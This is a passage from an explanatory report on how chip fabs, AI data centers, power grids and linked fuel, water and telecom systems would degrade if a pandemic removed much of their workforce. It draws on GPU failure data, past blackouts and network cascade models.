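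The thought experiment also optimistically assumes that the machines are left in good order. NXP's fabs suffered serious damage even with a crew on site, and if everyone vanished during a shift, nobody would be there to shut the equipment down safely. On the other hand, Lee removes every expert and leaves everyone else alive. A pandemic would kill people in every industry but leave some experts, and even a few who knew a process could save the other survivors years of guesswork.

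### Simpler chips and the ones already made

Survivors could begin with older chip designs instead of the most advanced ones. Older designs generally need fewer steps, and because their features are larger, a tiny particle is less likely to ruin a chip. At 99% success per step, a 100-step process has a yield of 37%, compared with less than 1% for 500 steps. Likewise, in Kremer's model, firms with less skilled workers do better to choose products that involve fewer tasks.

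Buyers could lower their standards, too. A presentation by the car-parts maker Denso, which Matsuo cites, put the acceptable defect rate at about one in a million for automotive chips and 200 in a million for consumer ones. In an emergency, consumer-grade chips might be good enough for a pump controller. But some old production lines would not be available. After the 2011 earthquake, Toshiba abandoned one plant's older, small-wafer line and concentrated on restoring the newer one. Older fabs may also need more manual work, which is presumably why STMicroelectronics wants humanoid robots in them.

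Chips keep working after the fab that made them stops. DCD's *Samsung foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m* notes that the state's data centers kept running during the Texas freeze while its chip plants stood idle. Buyers who need a steady supply of new chips would suffer first. Toyota took at least three months to recover its production after the 2011 earthquake, and a shortage of microcontrollers was one of the main causes. Renesas later urged its customers to keep 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips in stock. A data center could go longer without a delivery because it needs new chips only to expand or to replace failed ones.

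## Running without maintenance: data centers and aging grids

A data center's servers keep running after its technicians leave, and a power line stays up for some time after crews stop trimming the trees beneath it. The effect of losing workers therefore depends on how long they are gone as well as how many remain. A site can run normally for months and then fail, even if it loses no more workers, because nobody fixed the small faults that built up.

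### What gives out first

Suppose an ordinary data center loses all its staff overnight. The table gives rough lifetimes for the things that keep it running, though sites differ a lot.

| What fails | How long it lasts | When the countdown starts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Minutes | When grid power fails |
| Backup generator fuel | Usually days | When grid power fails |
| Cooling equipment | Unpredictable, perhaps weeks to a few years | Immediately |
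| Servers | Months to years | Immediately |

If the grid fails, the batteries only have to power the servers until the generators start, and the generators run until their fuel is gone. If the grid stays up, the site needs neither and runs until something inside it breaks.

Cooling is likely to be the first serious problem, because densely packed servers can overheat within minutes of losing it. Operators protect themselves with spare equipment. The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of operators most commonly install twice the power equipment they need, and another 40% install one extra unit.

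Spares add little time if nobody repairs anything. Suppose a site needs four cooling pumps and has five, and each pump breaks down once every five years on average. If a technician fixes every breakdown within a day, two pumps will be out together only about once in 450 years. With no technician, the second breakdown comes after 27 months on average. With eight pumps instead of five, the site would last about four and a half years.

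Backup power also needs people to test it. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators about the most common causes of their power-related outages. The top three were battery-backed supplies (39%), the switches that transfer the load to another source (34%) and generators (28%). This equipment should take over when the grid fails, so a neglected site could lose power in the first few minutes of a blackout, even with full fuel tanks.

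### How often AI hardware fails

If power and cooling hold, the servers set the limit. Some of the best public data come from AI training, where one faulty part can stop a very expensive job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. The yearly rate per GPU is

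$$\frac{419}{16{,}384 \times 54/365} \approx 0.17$$

or about one interruption per GPU every six years.

Newer figures are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. It estimates one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in a much smaller South Korean cluster that Lablup helped run.

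| Cluster | Number of GPUs | Failures or interruptions per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 0.17 |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 0.10 (assuming eight GPUs per server) |
| Meta, larger scale | 100,000 | 0.29 |
| Lablup | 504 | 0.22 |

The companies count failures differently, so the table can't show whether hardware is getting better or worse. But a rate between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable for AI clusters.

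### Which faults need a pair of hands

An interruption to a training run often leaves no lasting damage. About 78% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 training run had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, but people had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest. This is only limited reassurance, because software can move a job to a healthy machine without repairing the faulty one.

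Lablup sorts GPU errors by their remedy. Some memory errors only require restarting the program. Errors in the links between GPUs require resetting the GPU, and if the server can no longer detect a GPU, operators have to reboot the whole server. They can usually do all of this remotely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repairs on another large cluster that range from a software reboot to switching the power off and on, or handing the machine to its vendor.

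Estimates of how many failures need no repair vary widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts could resolve 73%. The share that needs no technician's visit should be higher, since neither figure includes faults that a remote reset would clear.

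A person or program still has to notice the fault. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a university supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. One memory error persisted for 17 days during testing because there was no monitoring to trigger a reset. Staff also had to replace GPUs that kept producing certain errors.

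AI already helps diagnose hardware faults. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that identifies which of a machine's more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty. It cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on machines with Google's own AI chips. But a technician still has to carry out the repair it prescribes. Often this just means unplugging a component and plugging it back in, which is easy but requires someone on site. If repeated attempts fail, expert technicians take over.

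Software can also give some warning. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, tested a system on four kinds of GPU fault at ByteDance. For the faults it caught, the median warning time was 17 to 36 hours, depending on the kind. This is long enough to move work off a failing machine, but it doesn't prevent the failure. Over half of the cluster's maintenance tickets concerned something physical, with 41% attributed to hardware and 13% to the building or its environment.

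### Decay without repair

If each working machine fails permanently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and nobody repairs or replaces any, the number left after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. This is *exponential decay*, the same curve that describes radioactive material. Half the machines are gone after $0.693/\lambda$ years, half of the rest after the same time again, and so on.

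Dividing interruptions by the number of GPUs makes the decay look slower than it would be. Wen and colleagues note that one failed component stops the whole machine. The machines Meta used hold eight GPUs each, so if nobody can fix a faulty GPU, the other seven may be lost with it. The table applies the Llama 3 rate both to the loss of single GPUs and to the loss of whole machines. Its second and third rows use the two restart figures that Kim and colleagues cite.

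| Interruptions that cause permanent loss | Half gone if only one GPU is lost each time | Half gone if all eight are lost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 years | 6 months |
| 77% | 5 years | 8 months |
| 27% | 15 years | 22 months |

The first row is certainly too pessimistic, because many interruptions come from software, and some servers with one bad GPU could keep using the others.

Failures also tend to come from a few bad machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Once the worst machines fail, the average failure rate falls. If 5% of Meta's servers caused half of the interruptions, and every interruption permanently disabled a server, about 46% of the servers would still be working after a year. If all the servers were equally reliable, only 25% would be.

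*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to machines and nobody repaired any, half the machines would fail within roughly one to three years. That seems a fair guess for an AI data center that still has power, cooling and someone to restart its software remotely.

The formula also assumes that old machines fail no more often than new ones, which is doubtful over long periods. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes nearly seven years of records of more than 30,000 GPUs from Titan, a US supercomputer. Titan held only 18,688 GPUs at a time, so its operators must have installed more than 11,000 replacements, though some were probably preventive. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, presumably because the air was warmer at the top. Poor cooling could therefore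 shorten servers' lives long before it shut them down.

### Training stops, services shrink

The same failures affect different kinds of work differently. In most large training runs, thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, and all of them must wait if one stops. A series system like this fails more often as it grows. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average, the first failure would probably come in less than half an hour.

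Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job of that size took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time went into useful training. They raised the figure to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that could keep training while a damaged group recovered, but the job still relied on a supply of working machines.

Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. A job that needs all 60 is a k-out-of-n system with $k = 60$ and $n = 63$, so it stops at the fourth permanent loss. If one in four of the recorded failures had needed a repair that nobody could make, the fourth loss would have come after about seven weeks, with more than 90% of the servers still working. If engineers were available, they could reconfigure the job and restart it on fewer machines.

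A model that answers users' questions usually runs as many separate copies. According to *LUMEN* (2026), a failure disables one group of processors, or everything on one server, while the other copies keep running. Capacity then declines gradually. Users might notice nothing at first if demand had also fallen, but once requests exceeded what the remaining copies could handle, the queue would grow as the repair crews' backlog did in the earlier example.

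### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft has tested what happens when nobody can reach the servers. In 2018, its Project Natick sank a sealed container of 855 servers off the coast of Scotland. Engineers could not go inside to fix broken components, as they can in an ordinary data center (Fortune, 2020). The container stayed underwater for 25 months and eight days, All About Industries reports.

Six of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in a parallel test on land, according to TechRadar. The land group was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

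Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* attributes the low failure rate mainly to the sea's stable temperature and the nitrogen that filled the container. Microsoft also suspected that technicians on land cause some failures by bumping into equipment while replacing parts. This fits a finding by Donnellan and colleagues that 92% of operators thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. An empty building might therefore have fewer new faults, at least for a while. But Natick changed the air, temperature and human presence together, so it can't show how much each mattered.

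Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without anyone touching them, but much weaker evidence that a data center can do without workers. It drew its electricity by cable from a grid that people ran on shore, and staff on land could manage the servers remotely. The cold sea also did some of the cooling that equipment has to do on land.

AI servers are also harder to keep running without maintenance. Those in the Llama 3 training run had about 1.4 interruptions each per year, while fewer than 3% of Natick's servers on land failed per year. That is a nearly fiftyfold gap, although the two measures aren't equivalent because many interruptions did no lasting harm. Microsoft has no plans for more underwater data centers, although the executive who ran its cloud operations told reporters that the Natick experiment had worked.

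### Few spare technicians, and robots on trial

Data centers that lost technicians in a pandemic would have to look for replacements in a labor market that was already short of them. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Competitors had hired staff away from 28% of them, and experienced people were retiring. *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (Weinschenk, 2025) found that companies ranked hiring among their three greatest challenges.

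In the survey, about 47% of operators had an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020, and only a tenth of these outages were serious or severe. Staff were there to contain these outages, and even a minor one might last much longer without anyone to end it. Among operators who had an outage, 89% said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, which suggests that reliability depends heavily on people doing routine work properly.

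Robots could eventually do some of the physical work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing three suppliers' robots, which swap network cables, restart servers, reseat components and cut power to equipment. Reseating would be especially useful because it fixes many of the faults that Google's system diagnoses.

The trials also show the robots' limits. Meta has found them unsuitable for the extensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, Techstrong IT reports. People still supervise the more delicate jobs, and one inspection robot's camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones, according to tbreak.

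Other companies are automating narrower tasks. Microsoft has developed robots that handle network connectors and clean optical fibers, and its long-term goal is "self-maintaining datacenters." Data Center Dynamics reports that Google has tested robots for managing hard drives. The robot dogs described in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) only patrol and guard the sites.

As of 2026, robots can do some of a technician's routine jobs, but no company has shown that they can maintain a whole data center. The robots themselves need spare parts and maintenance. They also work mostly around the servers, while many of the faults that shut down a site are in its power and cooling equipment.

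### Deferred maintenance on a grid

Lines and transformers can last for decades, much longer than servers, but they stand outdoors and need regular care. Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues explain that when crews miss maintenance and repairs, more and more equipment becomes unavailable, until the power system can no longer operate. They do not estimate how long this would take.

COVID-19 was too mild to test how power grids would run without maintenance. In South Africa, generator maintenance increased because lower demand allowed plants to shut down without leaving customers short of power. In India, a shortage of workers hampered repairs after Cyclone Amphan struck in May 2020, though the available crews deployed quickly and limited the delay. A deadlier pandemic would also reduce demand, but fewer crews would be available to do maintenance while plants were shut down.

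Because a grid has spare equipment, it can deteriorate for a long time before customers notice much, and then outages grow quickly. Suppose three lines supply a city, any one of them can carry the full load, and they fail independently. If each is out of service 1% of the time, all three are out together for about 30 seconds a year. If poor maintenance raises each line's downtime to 10%, the city loses power for about nine hours a year. At 30%, it loses power for about ten days a year.

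Real lines often fail together, which makes matters worse. Three lines may run side by side through the same forest, where one fire can disable them all.

### Venezuela's blackout

On March 7, 2019, most of Venezuela lost power, and some areas waited about a week to get it back. The country got roughly four-fifths of its electricity from one hydroelectric dam in the southeast and carried it to the cities over a few long, high-voltage lines. Engineers outside the government generally trace the blackout to a brush fire beneath these lines. The lines shut down, the dam's turbines suddenly had nowhere to send their power, and they shut down too. The government blamed sabotage by the United States, including a cyberattack, but never published convincing evidence.

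The state utility, Corpoelec, had been losing skilled workers for years, including experienced operators and maintenance workers. Inflation had reduced their wages to a few dollars a month, and many left the company or the country. The utility could not easily replace them at those wages. Former employees and union officials also complained of political appointments and pressure on staff.

Their absence probably contributed to two problems. Crews had not cleared enough vegetation under the lines, the same kind of neglect that increased faults during India's lockdown. Restarting the grid then took several attempts over several days. In a black start, operators must add generators and customers in small, balanced steps, a rare job that depends heavily on experience.

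But staffing was only part of the problem. Venezuela had rationed electricity in 2009 and 2010, when a drought lowered the water behind the dam. The government then spent billions of dollars on fuel-burning power plants. By 2019, many of these plants were unfinished, broken or short of fuel, and critics blamed corruption as well as neglect. Customers paid so little that the utility could not cover its costs. With more working plants near the cities, the loss of the lines might have blacked out part of the country instead of most of it.

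US sanctions came too late to have started the decline. Washington restricted the government's access to finance in August 2017 and imposed sanctions on the state oil company in January 2019, less than six weeks before the blackout. The sanctions may well have worsened the final stage by making fuel and spare parts harder to obtain.

The causes fed each other, so nobody can say exactly how much the loss of staff contributed. Low revenue meant low wages, low wages drove out workers, and plants broke down partly because fewer people maintained them. The most defensible conclusion is that underinvestment and mismanagement left the grid without a reserve, while the loss of skilled people made the triggering fault more likely and the recovery slower.

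Frequent outages in western cities had been a warning sign for years before the sudden collapse. National totals were a less useful sign, because the dam kept supplying most of the country until the day it stopped. The grid was weaker after it came back. Another large blackout followed less than three weeks later, and the government introduced rationing.

Venezuela's utility lost its workers over about a decade, so those who remained had time to decide which equipment to save. A lethal pandemic could remove as many workers in a few months. But most grids would start in much better repair than Venezuela's, with working spare plants and recently trimmed trees near their power lines, which might keep them running for the first few months. The next fire season or growing season would be harder, particularly for utilities that had moved maintenance workers into their control rooms.

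## Cascades through fuel, water and telecoms

A power plant with a full crew still stops if its fuel runs out, so counting a facility's own workers doesn't show whether a failure elsewhere is about to shut it down.

The dependencies that spread a cascade are often circular. Power plants need coal or gas, while mines and many gas pipelines need electricity. *Pandemic Influenza, Electricity, and the Coal Supply Chain* (Kelley and Osterholm, 2008) describes a longer loop, in which moving coal requires diesel and refining diesel requires electricity. Most large fuel-burning and nuclear plants need water for cooling, as do many data centers, and water utilities need electricity for their pumps. Repair crews need telecoms to contact the control room, and telecoms equipment needs power.

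When two industries depend on each other, a modest loss of workers can cause a much larger loss of output. Suppose a country gets all its electricity from coal and a fifth of its miners are missing. Coal output falls to 80% of normal, and so does electricity output. If the utilities then cut everyone's supply by a fifth, the mines have 80% of their workers and 80% of their power, so coal output falls to 64%. The next round brings it to 51%, and the tenth to about 11%. If the utilities instead give the mines all the power they need, coal output stays at 80%.

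### When two networks need each other

Physicists study such cascades with simplified networks of nodes, such as power stations or telephone exchanges, and the links between them. The *average degree*, $k$, is the average number of links per node. In a random network, the links connect nodes chosen at random.

The theory usually assumes that a node works only if it belongs to the largest connected cluster, because a small group cut off from the rest has nothing to draw on. If a fraction $p$ of the nodes survives some random damage, the share $P$ of the original nodes that still works in a very large random network satisfies

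$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)$$

The term $e^{-kP}$ is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the main cluster. As $p$ falls, $P$ shrinks continuously and reaches zero at $p = 1/k$. With four links per node, the main cluster lasts until only 25% of the nodes survive.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, joined two such networks, for example one for power and one for communications. Every node in each network depends on one node in the other, and the two fail together. A node now has to belong to the main cluster in both networks, so if they have the same average degree, the term in brackets appears twice:

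$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2$$

This small change produces a failure threshold. When $p$ falls to $2.4554/k$, the connected share is $1.2564/k$, and it then drops suddenly to zero. With four links per node, the two networks collapse when the share of surviving nodes falls to about 61%. Just before the collapse, about 31% of the nodes are still working.

| Nodes that survive the damage | Still working: one network | Still working: two interdependent networks |
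|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The collapse happens in several rounds. Suppose 60% of the nodes survive. Some of the surviving power nodes are cut off from the main cluster and stop working, which leaves 53%. Their partners in the communications network then stop too, cutting off other communications nodes and leaving 43%. Those failures spread back to the power network, where only 39% still work.

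Each round then does less damage, until the eighth removes only about 1.4% of the original nodes. After that, the losses grow again, and no main cluster is left after the fifteenth round. An observer could mistake the slowdown around the eighth round for the end of the cascade.

The 61% in this theory refers to sites, not workers. If every site is staffed like the control room described earlier, with 31 operators for 14 seats, 50% workforce availability leaves 76% of sites with enough staff and about 65% of the sites in the coupled networks working. At 40% availability, only 34% have enough staff, and the coupled networks collapse completely. A single network with the same staffing would still have about 16% of its sites working.

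Real networks rarely depend on each other at every point. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks in which only some nodes in each depend on the other. Suppose the damage begins in the power network, every telecoms node needs power, and each node has four links. If no power node needs telecoms, the telecoms network shrinks gradually and disappears when about 40% of the power nodes survive the initial damage. If every power node also needs telecoms, both networks collapse abruptly when 61% survive it. The collapse changes from gradual to abrupt when about 21% of the power nodes need telecoms.

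When the coupling is weak, failures still pass back and forth, but the damage grows smoothly with the initial loss. This is a good argument for batteries, fuel tanks and manual controls. A power station that can run for a day without telecoms is effectively uncoupled from them for that day.

But geography may make this less reassuring. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaced the random networks with square lattices, in which nodes link only to their neighbors. Any coupling between two lattices made the collapse abrupt. A single lattice held together until only 59% of its nodes survived, but two fully coupled lattices broke up when 83% of the nodes in each still survived. Real grids have some long lines as well as local ones, so they probably lie between the two models.

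### Electricity does not spread like a rumor

Engineers have a more basic objection to the simplest network models, in which trouble spreads from a failed node to its neighbors. When a line in a power grid fails, its current immediately shifts to other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) used data on 40 areas of the eastern US grid to simulate the random removal of nodes. They compared the loss of connections with the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flows. The correlation was only 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. A map of surviving connections is therefore a poor guide to how many customers have electricity.

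The error can go in either direction. Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts. Removing ten random nodes from an area of 336 to 1,473 nodes blacked out 20% of the load on average.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) questioned whether coupling infrastructure networks is harmful. They attached a communications network to a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and removed 5% of the nodes at random. The communications network let a control center see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed.

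They tried three versions:

| Link between power and communications | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Communications always have backup power | The grid keeps more customers supplied |
| Communications may fail where customers lose power | The grid keeps more customers supplied |
| Power equipment stops as soon as its communications fail | The grid keeps fewer customers supplied |

Korkali and colleagues consider the last version unrealistic because engineers try to prevent that kind of dependence. When simulated on their own, the grids declined more gradually than the simpler contagion model predicted, although the Polish grid broke up after less damage.

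*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a moderate number of links between two networks was best at preventing the largest cascades but made small ones more common. Korkali and colleagues instead always got the best result with either no coupling or full coupling, so the ideal amount of coupling seems to depend on the model.

The physical models are more convincing about grids, but they assume that the control center always chooses the best response and carries it out. A real control center needs enough qualified people, whom a pandemic may remove, or automation that works without them. If nobody uses the information that telecoms provide, the coupling still exposes the grid to risk but no longer benefits it. A grid that has lost its operators may therefore behave more like the pessimistic theory than a well-staffed one does, although the 61% threshold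 should not be applied to any real grid.

### Starting from the missing workers

None of these models includes a workforce. Kelley and Osterholm start with the workforce in their study of how an influenza pandemic would affect the supply of coal, which produced nearly half of US electricity when they wrote. They estimate that 30% absence in a mining region with more than 6,000 miners would keep 1,800 at home for days or weeks.

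A long-distance train carrying the coal might need 11 crews in succession. Each crew has memorized its own stretch of track, so moving one from elsewhere would not immediately solve a shortage.

Stockpiles would hide the problem at first. If a plant has enough coal for $S$ days of normal operation, burns a share $b$ of the normal amount and receives a share $r$, its stock lasts

$$T = \frac{S}{b - r}$$

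days. Kelley and Osterholm put the average stock at about 30 days, down from about 90 in the 1950s. If the plant keeps burning coal at the normal rate and deliveries fall by 20%, the stock lasts 150 days. If deliveries fall by half, it lasts 60 days. The industry expected a pandemic to reduce demand by 1–9%, and even the higher figure would extend the 60 days only to about 73.

When the stock runs out, output drops suddenly to the level that deliveries can support, which is 80% or 50% in these examples. This happens long after the workforce shrinks.

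Two derailments on a major US coal line in May 2005 had similarly delayed effects. The railroads reopened all the tracks within three weeks, but upgrade work then reduced some utilities' deliveries by 15–20% for months. By September, many power plants had less than ten days of coal, and some had only two. Utilities were still rebuilding their stocks in 2007. They saved coal partly by burning gas or buying electricity, which would be harder if a pandemic disrupted every fuel at once.

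During the 1918 influenza pandemic, US shipments of anthracite, a hard coal, fell about a sixth below normal. Some Kentucky mines closed for six weeks. Individual mines stopped while the total declined more gradually, as one would expect when mines need different minimum crews to operate. Influenza was not the only cause, because the First World War had also taken miners away.

Kelley and Osterholm warn that the grid could fail, but they do not calculate the threshold at which it would. Their figures are also for an older system that relied more on coal. Coal now produces less than a fifth of US electricity, and gas, which has largely replaced it, is much harder to stockpile at a power plant.

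Economists have taken a more formal approach with *input-output models*, which divide an economy into sectors and track what each buys from the others. *Probabilistic Modeling of Workforce-Based Disruptions and Input-Output Analysis of Interdependent Ripple Effects* (Orsi and Santos, 2010) added a way to calculate how much production is lost when workers are missing, and simulated a pandemic in Virginia.

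El Haimar and Santos (2015), in *A stochastic recovery model of influenza pandemic effects on interdependent workforce systems*, applied a related model to 65 sectors in the Washington, D.C., region. Its central equation is

$$q(t+1) = q(t) + K\left[A^* q(t) + c^*(t) - q(t)\right]$$

Here $q(t)$ lists the share of normal output that each sector has lost in week $t$. The matrix $A^*$ sets how much losses in one sector affect the others, $c^*(t)$ is the loss from reduced demand, and $K$ sets how quickly each sector recovers.

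The equation has no failure threshold. If the initial losses and the fall in demand both double, every later loss doubles too. Its sectors always recover unless another wave of disease arrives. El Haimar and Santos mention that a sector could lose so much that it collapses and can't recover, but their equation doesn't include this possibility.

The model can also understate how much one sector depends on another, because its data measure the links between sectors in money. Electricity is a small part of a phone company's costs, but the network cannot run without it.

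These simplifications are reasonable for a mild pandemic. An earlier version of the model used the 2009 influenza pandemic to estimate that sectors in the Washington region would lose between 0.3% and 12.66% of their output at the peak, and $5.2–9.4 billion altogether. The simplifications are much less reasonable if half the workforce is missing, because a proportional model cannot show a threshold unless one is built in.

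Huff, Beyeler and colleagues (2015) modeled the US food system in *How resilient is the United States' food system to pandemics?* and concluded that a severe pandemic could cause widespread food shortages if it removed more than 25% of the available labor. Such shortages would eventually affect the grid as well, because power workers need food.

The 25% figure marks where shortages become serious, but output may not drop sharply at that point. An earlier federal analysis, which Huff and colleagues cite, estimated that 25% less labor would cut food production by 49%. With 10% less labor, every part of the system would keep operating, though with major shortages. Losses that compound from one stage of production to the next could explain the 49% drop without a threshold. If each stage cuts output by 25%, 56% remains after two stages and 42% after three.

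COVID-19 provides a partial test of the 25% estimate. The 40% drop in US meat processing came in late April and May 2020, according to *Farmer and farm worker illnesses and deaths from COVID-19*. But *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (ASU News, 2026) reports that the food system absorbed such shocks over the whole year. This is encouraging about small losses of workers, but it provides little evidence about the 25% estimate because the country never lost close to a quarter of its food workers.

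### Gas and power in Texas

Wormuth and colleagues found no outbreak before COVID-19 that had a widespread effect on grid operations, so evidence about large cascades has to come from blackouts with other causes.

The freeze that shut the Austin chip plants in February 2021 also showed how tightly gas and electricity depend on each other. The cold raised demand for heating while freezing wells, pipes and power plants. Gas production in Texas fell by almost half, and many power plants that had survived the cold could not get enough fuel.

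Early on February 15, the grid's operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers. Some of the circuits they switched off powered gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as essential. This further reduced a gas supply that was already short, much as in the example of the mines. Frozen equipment was still the larger cause of the crisis.

More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days. Water systems also failed as pumps lost power and pipes burst. At one point, about half the state's residents were told to boil their water.

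The grid itself narrowly survived. Its frequency fell so low that generators would have started disconnecting automatically if it had stayed there a few more minutes. Operators prevented this by quickly cutting demand. Their success supports Korkali and colleagues' view that control can stop a cascade, but it required people at the grid operator and the local utilities to act within minutes in the middle of the night.

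Texas had most of its workers and could bring in help, food and equipment from other states. A grid with half its staff might have had the same few minutes to act, with fewer people to make decisions, and then waited much longer for plumbers, gas technicians and line crews.

### A blackout at lunchtime

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, the power grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal. An expert panel from Europe's grid operators attributed the blackout to rising voltage. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed it higher and made others disconnect. The final stage took seconds, too little time for people to intervene.

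Restoring the grid took much longer and depended heavily on people. Operators brought in electricity from France and Morocco, and hydroelectric plants started up without outside power. Staff then expanded the small areas that had power and joined them together. Portugal restored its transmission grid in about 12 hours, and Spain in about 15 and a half.

Control room staff had to agree each step with power plants, local distributors and neighboring countries, so they needed working telecoms. Grid companies have private communication links with backup power for this purpose. But many masts on the public mobile networks ran out of battery power within hours, so a company calling in a technician from home could have had trouble reaching one.

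The timing probably helped, because the blackout began at midday on a Monday, when many of the people needed for the restoration were already at work. The neighboring grids were also working normally and had electricity to spare. A pandemic would reduce the staff on duty and might weaken the neighboring grids at the same time.

### Why a dark grid stays dark

Most large power plants cannot start without outside electricity, because they need it to run their pumps, fans and controls. A black start begins with a few plants that can, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Operators send power from one of these along a line to a larger plant, which can then start.

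If operators reconnect too many customers at once, the frequency drops and the area may go dark again, but with too few, the voltage on a long, lightly used line can rise too high. Demand is hard to predict, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all switch on together. When two areas are running, operators must match their frequency and voltage before joining them.

A restart may therefore need more people than ordinary operation. Suppose a grid needs 40% of its workforce to keep running but 70% to restart. With 50% of its workers, it supplies everyone normally. If a storm then shuts it down, it stays down until enough workers return or the survivors find a way to restart it with fewer. This is hysteresis, with one staffing threshold for stopping and a higher one for restarting.

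A shortage of crews becomes harder to overcome as a blackout continues. Substations, where lines meet and voltage changes, have batteries that power their switches and protective equipment during a blackout, typically for several hours. Suppose crews must visit 60 substations, each visit takes an hour including travel, and the batteries last eight hours. Ten crews finish in six hours. Five crews reach only 40 substations before the batteries run out. If each of the remaining 20 then takes three hours, because the crew has to bring a generator, the job takes 20 hours, more than three times as long as with ten crews.

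Telecoms equipment has the same problem. As restoration takes longer, more batteries run down and it becomes harder to coordinate the people who could recharge them. During the Texas freeze, many of the generators reserved for a black start also broke down or had trouble getting fuel, so a complete collapse there might have lasted weeks.

Operators of a short-staffed grid therefore have a strong reason to disconnect some customers early, as Texas did. The part that stays on can supply power to restart the rest. Engineers could also divide the grid into areas small enough for the remaining staff to manage. Both measures would leave many people without electricity, but the grid might decline gradually instead of blacking out completely.

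### Power plants of their own

Some data centers are reducing their dependence on the grid. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) describes AI companies installing gas generators on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. One large computing cluster has used dozens of portable turbines. In South Korea, chipmakers have also turned to gas-fired plants, built or planned near some of their fabs.

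A site with its own gas generators can keep running through a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, as long as gas still arrives. Such a site could also have escaped the order that cut off power to the Austin fabs. But a data center cannot store much gas, and the wells, processing plants and pipelines that supply it also depend on workers. Some pipeline compressors burn gas from the line, but others run on grid electricity, so a blackout can also reduce the gas supply.

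Keeping a grid connection as well makes a site safer, but only if the two supplies fail separately. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the site loses both for less than an hour a year. If half of the gas failures happen during grid failures, it loses both for almost two days a year. The Texas freeze suggests that the second assumption is closer to the truth in a severe emergency.

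On-site equipment can also be hard to replace. Horton reports that waits of more than five years are common for large gas turbines, and that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Large private power systems need these transformers, as the public grid does. They also need people to run and repair the turbines, and a site without a grid connection has no outside backup power while it looks for replacements.

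## Partial and near-total mortality compared

A pandemic removes customers as well as workers, which is the best reason to expect gradual decline. If half of a country's people died, the survivors would need roughly half as much electricity, and half the workforce might be able to supply it. There would also be twice as many power plants, transformers and servers per person. Companies could close their worst plants and use them for spare parts.

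Some workers are still needed when demand falls, as New York's control room staff were. Networks don't shrink with the population either. If every second house on a street is empty, the street still needs its whole power line and water main.

Suppose a system needs a share $f$ of its normal workforce at any level of output, and the rest of the work rises and falls with output. If a share $s$ of the workers survives, they can support this share of normal output:

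$$Y = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

The numerator is the workforce left after the fixed jobs are filled, and the denominator is the same quantity in normal times. If $s$ is below $f$, output is zero. The table assumes that fixed labor is 30% of the workforce and that customers die at the same rate as workers.

| Workers surviving | Output | Output per surviving customer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 95% |
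| 70% | 57% | 82% |
| 50% | 29% | 57% |
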